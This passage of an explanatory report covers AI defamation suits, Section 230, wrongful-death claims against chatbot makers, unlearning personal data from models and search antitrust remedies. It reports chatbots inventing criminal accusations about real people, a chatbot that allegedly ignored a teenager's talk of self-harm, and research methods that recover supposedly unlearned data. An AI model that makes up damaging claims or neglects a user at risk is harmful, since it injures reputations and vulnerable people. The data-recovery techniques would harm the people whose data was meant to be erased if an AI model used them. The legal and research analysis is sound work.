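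Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that the court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, the first being that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) explains the other two. The judge found no fault, after hearing expert evidence on OpenAI's efforts to reduce false output, and rejected the argument that releasing software that can hallucinate is itself negligent. Walters also testified that he had suffered no actual damage. The negligence finding could help other developers considerably if other courts adopt it. The finding about readers depended on Riehl being unusually well informed, and most victims will be defamed to people who know less.

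Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a stronger case on the facts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers began cancelling contracts late in 2024, and that some told the company Google showed it had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, though no such suit existed. The complaint describes one customer who read the accusation, heard the chief executive deny it and still backed out of a $150,000 contract. Wolf River estimates its total losses at $110 million to $210 million.

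According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the company suing Google does not appear to be a public figure, so it has to prove a lower level of fault, and its evidence of lost business makes its case considerably stronger than earlier ones. Google wanted to move the case to federal court, where judges have a reputation for dismissing more suits, but a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026 because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. The trial court has not yet decided whether Google is liable.

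Starbuck's case against Google is weaker on damage but stronger on notice. He lists 22 statements that Google's AI products made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had raped a minor, stalked an ex-wife who does not exist and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss the suit. That ruling is also limited, because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed. She did not have to decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can.

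Part of Starbuck's evidence was the chatbot's own output, which stated that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Claims Journal reported that the judge would not rule out, before the parties exchange evidence, that the tool can review its own programming. That is generous, because a chatbot can easily produce a plausible number when asked how many people it has misled. The real number would have to be sought in Google's server logs.

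Two other suits ended before any judge ruled on the main question. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft after Bing's AI summary merged him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, but a court sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024. Starbuck settled with Meta in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias. Such private settlements set no precedent for other victims.

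### The case that Section 230 covers some AI output

OpenAI did not win on Section 230, and Google did not rely on it in its motion against Starbuck. As of February 2026, Baughman writes, no court had explicitly extended it to generative output. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, Sam Altman of OpenAI appeared to distance AI companies from broad reliance on the law before a Senate committee in 2023, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the Supreme Court that it might not cover them. Volokh warned against immunity in 2023 and takes the same position in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

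There is nevertheless a good argument that Section 230 protects some AI-generated text. Under the material-contribution test, protection depends on who made the content unlawful, which may not be whoever chose the words. Suppose that a forum post falsely claims a dentist has lost her licence, and an AI Overview reports that a forum user says so and links to the post. The sentence is new, but everything defamatory in it came from the post, and the dentist can sue the post's author. Section 230 would protect a snippet quoting the post, and it is hard to see what a fair paraphrase adds to the harm.

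Courts have protected companies that changed the form of other people's content more than that. In 2019 a federal appeals court protected Google, Microsoft and Yahoo for converting scam locksmiths' false locations into map pins. The companies drew the pins, but they used neutral software that relied on what the scammers wrote. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) similarly advises the law firm's clients that the defence is stronger the closer a tool comes to organising users' content. It also cites a 2024 ruling that X did not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts.

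The O'Kroley ruling should not cover merged identities, though a developer might argue that it does because that snippet also created a false impression by putting two true texts side by side. Google's software had only cut and joined text from a page, whereas Bing's summary in the Battle case introduced the terrorism conviction with "However, Battle was sentenced", wording that came from neither man's biography and made two people appear to be one. Baughman answers the broader claim that chatbots merely remix what others wrote by citing Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have met, and that this has never excused a libel.

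The argument therefore works for faithful summaries but not for invented claims, which is close to the line EFF proposes. In practice it may not help developers much. Whether a summary is faithful is a question of fact, and Crowell & Moring notes that a federal court in California treated the extent of Meta's contribution the same way in two suits over AI tools for advertisers. Judges can seldom settle such questions at the start of a case, and Section 230 is valuable mostly because it lets defendants get cases dismissed early.

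In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made it harder for platforms to use Section 230 to end lawsuits early. Meta and TikTok face thousands of suits claiming that their apps addict children, and they tried to appeal immediately when a trial judge let many of the claims proceed despite Section 230. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the court refused to hear the appeal. It held that the law provides a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued, so the companies must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), objected that the law works by ending bad cases early, and that small sites will delete lawful posts rather than pay for a trial.

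Masnick is right about the cost, but trial judges can still dismiss a claim at the outset, and the judge in this litigation had dismissed some. Companies can no longer get a quick appeal when a judge refuses. They also still have strong protection from liability for other people's posts. In April the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over anti-Rohingya content on Facebook in Myanmar, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026).

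### Deaths and injuries

The suits over deaths have moved furthest from search law, because the families mostly do not allege false statements. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged negligence, wrongful death and product liability. According to *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*, by the plaintiffs' firm AWKO Law, she said the product drew him into intense emotional exchanges, did nothing when he spoke of harming himself and had no meaningful age check.

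Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and did not invoke Section 230 (Fortune, 2025). In 2025 the federal judge let the main claims proceed, holding that the company plausibly owed users a duty of care because the risks of a humanlike chatbot were foreseeable. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the design caused the death. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, brought a similar suit against OpenAI over his suicide.

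Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that such cases go forward because the plaintiffs challenge the system's design rather than the act of publishing. Families of people killed in a shooting at Florida State University have gone further by suing OpenAI over the deaths of people who were not its users. According to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, they argue that ChatGPT reasons and analyses while interacting directly with users, unlike a "passive repository for information".

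An older precedent about books favors developers. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, eaten what they picked and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability covers objects, not the ideas in a book, and that publishers have no duty to check those ideas. It treated aeronautical charts differently because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that faulty software might also count as a product. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom resembles the encyclopedia, but one that keeps a suicidal child talking resembles a badly designed tool. Judges have no search case to guide them on what care the maker of such a chatbot owes.

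The families' main difficulty will be proving cause, because a defendant can usually point to other possible causes of a suicide. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make such claims easier in Europe. It treats software as a product and does not require claimants to prove fault. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not damage to reputation, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

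### Complaints and warnings

The complaint procedure is the part of search law most likely to survive. The Munich judges left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint, since the publisher had complained twice. Complaints also matter in American defamation law, because a public figure such as Starbuck must prove that the company knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It is very hard to show that anyone at Google knew what a model was about to write, so the most obvious evidence is a complaint that Google received and ignored.

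Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023, and a Google employee who tried to help told him two months later that she had failed and was resigning. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. Five of the 22 statements date from 14 August. Quinn Emanuel cautions that courts measure fault at the moment of publication, so a later complaint does not prove it. A complaint about a newspaper article usually comes too late, because the paper is already in print. But a chatbot publishes again each time it answers, so a complaint in July can count against an answer in August.

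Complaining about a model's claim is less effective than complaining about a link, because the model may repeat the claim in other words, as happened to the Munich publisher. A workable duty would have to cover the claim in any wording, which is much harder to carry out and verify.

It would also invite abuse. The 2018 German rule let Google refuse doubtful complaints, but the Munich judges dropped the requirement that a violation be obvious. A restaurant that failed a hygiene inspection could now object to an accurate summary of it, and Google might delete the summary because it has little to gain from any one sentence. The judges relied on Google's ability to check the sources, but a company that faces a large fine for keeping a sentence and no penalty for removing it has little reason to spend much time checking.

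Warnings that AI makes mistakes will remain on the screen as well, though their legal value depends on the reader. They helped OpenAI in Georgia, where Riehl had seen the terms of use and knew that ChatGPT tends to make things up. In Munich, Google argued that everybody knows not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges applied a press-law doctrine that protects people who read only the front page. Under that doctrine, a statement that makes sense by itself must be accurate by itself, and the overview carried no warning in its text. They added that the feature would have little value if users had to check every sentence, which is a problem for companies that sell these products as research assistants. In Starbuck's case, Google pointed to a disclaimer, but the complaint did not mention one, so the argument remains undecided.

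Wolf River's cancelled contracts may be the best evidence yet that readers take false output as fact despite disclaimers, because customers who abandon a $150,000 purchase have evidently believed what they read.

### What would settle it

In the United States, a verdict for Wolf River would do more than any ruling so far to show what ordinary negligence means for a company that generates text about strangers. A jury would have to decide whether Google should have compared the overview with its sources, a check the Munich judges expected. If the jury finds for Google because its safeguards matched the industry's, as the Georgia judge found for OpenAI, most private victims will have little chance of winning damages.

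A federal appeals ruling on whether Section 230 covers AI text is probably further away. Wolf River and Starbuck are both suing in state courts, and defendants have mostly not raised Section 230 as a defence. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers Silicon Valley, a developer that raises it and loses must now usually wait until the end of the case to appeal, while a plaintiff whose whole case is dismissed can appeal immediately. The first appeal will therefore probably come from a case the developer won, and a decision before 2028 is unlikely. Congress could act sooner, but Senator Josh Hawley's bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230 dates from 2023 and has not passed.

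In Europe, the clearer question is whether Article 6 of the DSA, the liability exemption for hosts, covers generated text. The Munich court held that Google could not use the exemption because it did more than host, and it decided this without consulting the EU Court of Justice. A German appeals court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. If that court then held that generated text falls outside Article 6 altogether, the ruling would bind courts in all 27 member states and would apply to ChatGPT and Claude as much as to Google. If it held instead that an overview can count as hosted content when it sticks to its sources, European law would be close to the line that the material-contribution test suggests for the United States.

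## Can a person's data be removed from a model?

The Munich judges ordered a company to stop repeating a false AI answer, but such an order doesn't help someone who wants to remove information that is true but old, such as a debt paid off long ago. Since 2014, Europeans have been able to ask search engines to stop showing such information in results for their names. Some now want the same from model developers, but developers have no list of links to edit.

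### The Google Spain ruling

A Google search for Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, used to bring up an old newspaper notice about the forced sale of his property over social security debts. The newspaper, La Vanguardia, refused his request to stop showing the notice, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain*. Spain's data protection authority told Google to withdraw the links. Google challenged this in court, and the Spanish judges asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) what EU law required.

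In *Google Spain and Google* (2014), Google argued that its software handles everything on the web without singling out personal data, and that it neither knows nor controls what the pages contain. The CJEU rejected both arguments. A search engine collects, stores, organises and displays personal data, and the law counts each of those steps as processing even if the company doesn't distinguish personal data from other data. Google also decides why and how it does this, which makes it a controller, the party that must comply with data protection law.

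The judges explained why the search engine should be held responsible separately from the newspaper. Searching a person's name produces a structured overview of their life, drawn from pages that would otherwise be very difficult, if not impossible, for a stranger to connect. A link in those results can therefore intrude on someone's privacy more than the page itself does. Newspapers may also benefit from legal exemptions for journalism that a search engine apparently cannot claim.

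Google may have to delist a page from searches for a person's name even though its publication is lawful. A historian researching property auctions in the 1990s could still find an auction notice by searching for other words.

Google must weigh each request against the public's interest in finding the information. The individual's rights take priority by default, and the individual does not have to show that the link causes harm. The public interest can prevail for particular reasons, such as the person's role in public life. A link to accurate information can also become unjustified as the information ages. The notice about Costeja González was 16 years old by the time of the ruling, and the CJEU saw no particular reason why the public should be able to find it by searching his name, though it left the final decision to the Spanish court.

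A later ruling limited where Google must delist links. France's data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for delisting links only on its EU sites. The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019) held that EU law does not require worldwide delisting, because many countries do not recognise a right to delisting or balance privacy against access to information differently. Google must delist on all its EU versions and seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the link through a foreign version. National authorities may still order worldwide delisting under their own standards.

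The other ruling came after two managers of investment companies asked Google to drop articles that they called inaccurate. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022), the CJEU required the person who complains to prove that a significant part of the information is manifestly inaccurate, using evidence that he or she can reasonably be expected to find. Google must act on sufficient evidence, but it does not have to investigate, and it may refuse if the inaccuracy is not obvious. The managers had also complained about thumbnail photographs, which the court said must be weighed separately because Google displayed them without the articles they came from. A chatbot does something similar when it presents a fact from an article on its own.

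### Google as the first judge

Under the 2014 ruling, people must first ask the search engine to remove a link, and can go to a data protection authority or a court only if it refuses. Google's staff therefore make the first decision. By 16 February 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 links and had delisted 51.3% of the links it had decided on, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. Private individuals have made about nine in ten requests since 2016, and the rest came from minors, companies, politicians and others.

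Google received about 177,000 requests to remove search results in 2024, up from 119,000 in 2019, judging by its running totals. Polish requests rose from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026), and most concerned links to false content.

The best account of how Google decides on delisting requests is *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), written by Google's own employees. It covers 3.2 million links that about 500,000 people had asked Google to delist, 44.5% of which met the criteria. A reviewer examines every request manually, checking that it is valid and then considering who is asking, what the page contains and who published it. Google granted about 3% of the requests about political activity and up to 100% of those in the most sensitive categories,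 such as medical information. One thousand requesters, many of them law firms and reputation managers, accounted for 16% of the links.

In one of its published examples, Google removed 12 links about an Austrian who had faced legal proceedings, later dropped, over banned nationalist lyrics on a fraternity invitation. The person had been a student at the time and was not involved in politics. In another, Google refused to remove 11 links about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional practice.

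Courts used to make decisions like these after hearing both sides. Under the 2014 ruling, a person whose request Google refuses can take it to an authority, but the CJEU described no similar route for a newspaper whose article Google removes from the results for a person's name. Outsiders cannot check Google's decisions, because it keeps the details private to protect the people who ask.

On the other hand, Google has refused to remove almost half of the links people reported. A company that wanted only to avoid trouble would have granted nearly every request. This is some evidence against the fear that model developers will delete whatever anyone complains about. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Google's reviewers could read the page in dispute, while a developer who receives a complaint about a generated answer may have no page to check.

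### Does the ruling apply to model developers?

Much of the reasoning in the 2014 Google Spain ruling fits a chatbot at least as well as a search engine. OpenAI decides what its models train on and what they are for, so the argument that it does not single out personal data should fail, as it did for Google. A paragraph answering "Who is this person?" is also closer to a finished profile than a list of links is.

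The ruling leaves developers one possible defence. The CJEU required a search engine to comply within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google could easily remove a link, but a developer can argue that nobody knows how to remove a single fact reliably from a model's weights.

### One request, four remedies

Suppose a nurse named Anna Keller was charged in 2011 with stealing drugs from a hospital in Graz and acquitted a year later. A local newspaper's archive still has the report of the charge, and two other websites have copied it. When a prospective employer asks a chatbot about her, it mentions the theft. She asks the developer to stop the chatbot from mentioning it.

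The quickest remedy is to exclude the newspaper's page from retrieval when someone asks about her. This is the chatbot equivalent of delisting, and the developer can limit it to European users. But the model writes its own search queries, and one of them might be "hospital drug thefts Graz", which would not trigger a filter on her name. The search would then return the page, and the model might put her name in its answer. The developer also has to find the two copies. Even if it finds both, the model may have learned the story in training and could repeat it without searching.

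An output filter covers both routes. It checks the answer before the user sees it and stops it if her name appears, or if her name appears near words about theft. Late in 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery. Blocking a name also blocks answers about every other Anna Keller, including one who wants customers to find her shop, and it misses descriptions such as "the nurse acquitted in Graz in 2012". The story also stays in the weights, so if the developer has published them, anyone who downloads the model gets the story without the filter.

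Unlearning changes the model's weights. To unlearn a story, the developer typically collects text about it and runs ordinary training backwards, so that each step makes the correct words less likely. It also trains the model on other text to protect the rest of its knowledge. If this works, the chatbot cannot tell the story from memory, however the user phrases the question. But the developer cannot easily tell whether the story is gone or only hard to reach. Web search could still fetch the article, so the person would need the retrieval filter too. Unlearning also affects every user of that model worldwide, although the 2019 ruling did not require worldwide removal. To limit it to Europe, a developer would have to run a separate European model.

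Finally, the developer could delete the three reports from its training data and train a new model from scratch. If the developer had found every copy, the story would not be in the new model's training data. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes retraining as the gold standard but says it takes too much computing power for modern models. No company will retrain a frontier model for one nurse. However, developers regularly replace their models, and leaving three pages out of the next training run takes little effort. In the meantime, the old model remains in use, and web search can still find the newspaper's page.

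All four remedies depend on the claim having a source. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). As in the Munich case, probably no page contained the claim, and a model retrained without any mention of him might have less information about him and guess more. Holmen needed a correction, which delisting never provided.

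### Tests of whether models forget

Unlearning is the only one of the four that is meant to remove data from an existing model. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 400 invented people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. The researchers trained two small open models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, to memorise these details, then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of them.

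One method left postcodes recoverable from the DeepSeek model even though it seemed to have removed them. Asked for a postcode that it was supposed to forget, the model produced nonsense. The researchers then made it choose, for each of the six characters, the letter or digit that it rated least likely, and this recovered nearly 97% of the characters in the forgotten postcodes. This worked because unlearning of this kind pushes the right answer to the bottom of the model's ranking. For example, if a postcode begins with K and unlearning has made K the least likely letter, anyone who looks at the bottom of the ranking can find it.

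Another method trained the model to answer "I don't know". It scored 82% for forgetting years of birth, but the score fell to 3% when the researchers limited the model's answers to digits that could form a plausible year. A third method resisted this kind of probing better, but the model had forgotten less to begin with, and a wider search of its most likely postcodes still came closer to the truth than random guessing.

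Reading the least likely characters did no better than chance on a comparison model that had never been trained on the details, so the recovered postcodes must have come from traces that unlearning left in the other models.

The 97% figure does not estimate how much someone could extract from a commercial chatbot. The postcode test covered only five people, and the models were tiny by frontier standards and deliberately trained to memorise the data. The attack also requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which a ChatGPT user does not have. But the experiment shows that a model can fail to answer while its weights still contain the answer, so an auditor who can only ask questions cannot certify that data has been deleted. Hu and colleagues also found that the settings that resisted recovery often made the model less useful in general, which gives developers a reason to prefer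 weaker settings.

Ordinary users have simpler ways to recover removed information. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compared forgetting methods that change a model's instructions with those that change its weights. It found that models that pass the standard tests of forgetting may still reveal the information when a user rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role.

Knowledge that seems to have been removed can also come back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested this by making models unlearn facts about invented authors and then training them on the same facts again. Models that had unlearned by standard methods recovered the facts quickly, which suggests that they had kept much of them. A newer method slowed the recovery but did not match retraining from scratch.

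That test retaught the model the same facts it had lost, which a developer would not normally do. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that models can also recover unlearned material after harmless further training, largely because the new text has a similar sentence structure to the unlearned text. If that is right, training a model on thousands of ordinary sentences about court cases could bring back part of what it had unlearned about Keller. Developers update their products constantly, so a deletion that passes inspection may not last more than a few months.

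*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, September 2026), a review of the field, concludes that testing a model alone cannot establish that information is gone from a system that also has web retrieval, stored memories and later updates. The employer's chatbot, for instance, might have saved a note about the theft from the first conversation.

### What regulators have decided

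European authorities have received several complaints of this kind and have not settled the question. In August 2023 Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher, complained in Poland that ChatGPT had written a biography of him that was full of errors and that OpenAI would not correct it. The Polish authority opened an investigation and warned that it would be slow, according to CPO Magazine.

The Austrian privacy group noyb filed the next complaint in April 2024, for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The error would be easy to prove, because a birth certificate would satisfy the CJEU's 2022 standard of proof. But OpenAI told him that it was not possible to correct the data, according to noyb in The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024).

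In March 2025 noyb also filed a complaint for Holmen. According to Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, it asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, fine-tune the model to prevent similar errors, and pay a penalty. The fine-tuning order matters most, because deleting an old answer does not affect the next one. But the authority would be prescribing the same kind of technique that failed in the experiments.

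Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went furthest, temporarily banning ChatGPT from using Italians' data in March 2023 and fining OpenAI €15 million in late 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

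A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main European base. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024. PPC Land (2026) explains that the Garante therefore lost its power over the case about nine months before it issued the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the annulled decision as the only final one of its kind in Europe.

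Even if the fine had stood, it would not have helped Anna Keller. The Garante's case concerned training, transparency, a data breach and age checks, and nobody in it had asked OpenAI to remove their data from a model. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent, but that finding also concerns how the data was collected, not how a person can have it removed.

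A right to erasure can apply to a model's weights only if the model contains personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, declined to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and told authorities to decide case by case (EDPB, 2024). According to slides from the board's secretariat (EDPB, 2025), a model can be anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data used in training directly from it or obtain such data by querying it.

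The unlearning experiments bear on both parts of that test. Any user of a public chatbot can rephrase a question, so the model has to withstand such queries. Reading the least likely characters is direct extraction, which is easiest when a developer has published the weights. The same unlearned model might therefore count as anonymous while it runs on a company's servers but not once anyone can download it.

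The board also accepted that a developer's legitimate interest can justify training on personal data if the developer passes a three-step test, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Google's search engine could rely on the same legal ground in 2014, but people can object to such processing for reasons specific to their own situation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that AI training can rest on legitimate interest. The change would make training legally safer for developers, but unless lawmakers also limited the right to object, developers would still have to answer requests like Keller's one at a time.

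### What is likely to happen to the next request

As with search, the company will be the first to decide on each removal request. OpenAI already takes requests through an online form, much as Google does, and no authority has the staff to read hundreds of thousands of complaints a year. If developers follow Google's practice, they will publish totals and a few anonymised examples, and outsiders will be unable to check the other decisions.

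The remedy will probably also resemble delisting. When the Irish authority or an EU court first rules on a removal request against a model developer, it will more likely than not accept filters on retrieval and output, perhaps with a duty to leave the material out of the next training run. Developers can do both, and they can limit the filters to Europe. This prediction would be wrong if the first ruling ordered a developer to retrain or withdraw an existing model. A ruling before 2028 seems unlikely. The Irish authority refused to investigate a complaint it received on the GDPR's first day in 2018, and an EU court did not find the refusal unlawful until January 2025, according to PPC Land.

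People will not be able to check whether their data has been removed from a model as they can with search. Costeja González could type his name into Google and see whether the link was gone. Keller could ask the chatbot about herself fifty times, get only harmless answers, and still not know what it will tell an employer who phrases the question differently.

An authority could reasonably order a developer to unlearn personal data if unlearning passed a test on a frontier-sized model. The developer would unlearn a set of personal details from the model, train a second model without them, and give independent auditors the weights of both. Unlearning would pass if the auditors could not tell which model had been trained on the details, even after several months of ordinary updates. The standard methods have so far failed easier versions of this test on small models.

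The CJEU would have to settle whether a model's weights are personal data, and it has not yet ruled on this. If it held that weights are personal data whenever an expert could extract someone's details from them, the right to erasure would apply to the model itself. Developers that keep their weights private could at least try to comply, but a developer that has published its weights could change only its own copy.

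## Will the market for models close as search did?

Developers will decide most requests to remove personal data, as Google does for search. The fewer developers there are, the more power this gives each of them. Google has handled around nine in ten searches for more than a decade, so its decisions reach almost everyone. People and businesses can still choose among several developers with models of similar quality. Whether that lasts depends on whether the forces that closed search to new competitors also act on models.

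### Why search closed

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. He found that user data, paid defaults and the cost of building an index all kept rivals out. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) details his findings. The brief argues the department's side of the case, but the figures are the judge's.

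A search engine improves by recording what people type, which results they click, how long they stay and whether they come back to try another link. It uses these records to correct misspellings, decide which pages to index and rank the results. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its US rivals combined, and 19 times as many on phones. Google trained one ranking signal on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Rivals are at the greatest disadvantage on rare queries, which a small engine may never have received before.

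Google got many of its queries by paying to be the default, the search engine that a device or browser uses unless the user changes it. In 2021 it paid browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion, almost four times all its other search costs combined. About half of US queries went through search boxes that these contracts covered. Another 20% came through user-downloaded copies of Chrome, which also default to Google. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be free to make other engines the default while keeping its share of the revenue, and Google refused. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, and Judge Mehta found that the payments also gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine.

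The cost of an index was probably the weakest of these barriers taken alone. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, raised enough money to build its own index and an AI ranking model, and it could answer 60% of queries itself. But it could not become the default on phones and browsers, and it closed within four years of launching. After results like that, investors treated search as a "no fly zone".

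Rival search engines cannot solve the whole indexing problem with money either. According to PPC Land, the European Commission found that many large sites allow only a few crawlers, to save bandwidth, while nearly all allow Google's because they need to appear in its results.

More users gave Google better data and more advertising revenue, and it spent part of that revenue on the next round of contracts to be the default search engine, which brought in more users.

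### Do people stay with Google because it is the default?

Google explains its success more simply, arguing in its appeal that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the engine that gave their users the best experience and earned them the most money, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Economists have tried to separate the effect of the quality of Google's results from the effect of being the default.

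For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran a field experiment with Americans who search on desktop computers. They made some Google users choose between search engines, paid others to try Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and changed a third group's default from Google to Bing to see who would change it back.

Allcott and colleagues found that requiring people to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of changing a setting cannot be the main reason that people use Google. People who were paid to try Bing had a higher opinion of it afterwards, and many wanted to keep using it. Many of those whose default was changed to Bing never changed it back. In the economists' model, removing all these obstacles to switching would double Bing's share but still leave Google well ahead.

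Researchers conclude in ProMarket that Google's results are better, but that people overestimate the gap and seldom think about which engine they are using. This fits Judge Mehta's finding that users rarely change the default, and it casts doubt on the remedy regulators have tried most often, a screen that asks people to choose a search engine. Most people shown the screen pick the name they know, but they change their minds after using another engine.

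Country-level evidence points the same way, with one important exception. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compares measures against Google's default position on Android phones. The measures cut Google's market share by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but by more than ten points in Russia and Turkey. Earlier estimates by the same researchers, in VoxEU, were under two points for the EEA, seven for Russia and 12 for Turkey, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the gap is large in both sets of estimates.

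Decarolis and colleagues attribute the difference to details such as how many users a measure covered and local market conditions. Most Russians already knew the search engine Yandex, and many preferred it. In most of Europe, few people recognised the alternatives on the screen. Choice screens seem to work when people already want one of the alternatives.

That is encouraging for AI assistants, because ChatGPT is at least as well known as Gemini, so a choice screen for assistants might work more as it did in Russia than as it did in the EEA. However, none of these studies tested assistants, and the American experiment did not cover phones. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, 2026) sets up an experiment that changes the default search engine on people's phones and checks later whether the change lasted. The same design would suit assistants well.

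### What the antitrust remedies changed

The European Commission's 2017 Google Shopping decision ordered Google to treat rival price-comparison sites the same as its own. Google responded by letting rivals bid for places in the shopping box at the top of the results, with its own shopping service bidding against them. The rivals got space on the page, but had to pay Google much of what each click was worth. The EU Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

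The 2018 Android decision concerned contracts that required phone makers to install Google Search and Chrome if they wanted Google's app store. From April 2019, Google showed users in Europe lists of five search apps and five browsers the first time they opened the app store after an update. Decarolis and colleagues note that people could install as many of the apps as they wanted. A search app installed this way was added to a phone that already had Google's.

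A new choice screen followed in 2020, and Google auctioned the places beside its own name. Ostrovsky (2020) showed in *Choice Screen Auctions* that which rivals appeared depended heavily on whether engines paid per selection or per appearance. Suppose one engine earns €8 from each user and 2% of people would choose it, while another earns €3 and 10% would choose it. If engines pay per selection, the first can bid up to €8 and wins. If they pay per appearance, each appearance is worth 16 cents to the first and 30 cents to the second, so the more popular engine wins. Google charged per selection, which favoured engines that earned a lot from a few users. It dropped the auction in 2021 and made the places free.

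The legal case ended on 2 July 2026, when the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed a fine of about €4.1 billion in *Google Android* (2026). This was slightly less than the Commission had imposed, because a lower court had rejected the part of its decision about revenue-sharing deals. The judges accepted that users tend to stay with pre-installed apps, and that Google had not shown that the quality of its services alone explained users' behavior. They also held that the Commission need not always reconstruct how the market would have developed without the contracts. That will help regulators in any later case about AI assistants, since nobody can observe how the market would have developed if Gemini had never been on phones.

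The American remedies go further by giving rivals things they lack as well as banning conduct. Judge Mehta's six-year judgment, entered in December 2025, bars Google from making exclusive distribution deals. Google must give qualified competitors a one-time snapshot of some of its search index data and share some of its user data with them. For five years it must also sell them its search results and text advertisements, an arrangement called syndication. A competitor may use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries in the first year and a smaller share each year after that, so that it has to build its own engine in the meantime.

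Google may still pay to be the default, as long as its partners can change the default each year and set a different one in, for example, a private browsing mode. The government had asked for a ban on such payments. Judge Mehta agreed that a ban could stimulate competition and that, without one, partners would tend to stay with Google, which can pay the most. He rejected the ban because losing the money might harm browser and phone companies, although he could not say with certainty that it would. He also thought AI companies were better placed to compete for the deals than search engines had been.

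Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling thrown out, arguing that competition on the merits "never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The US Department of Justice argues that a court must first identify remedies that would restore competition, and may consider harm to Google's partners only when choosing among them. State governments warn that Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The government did not appeal against the judge's refusal to make Google sell Chrome.

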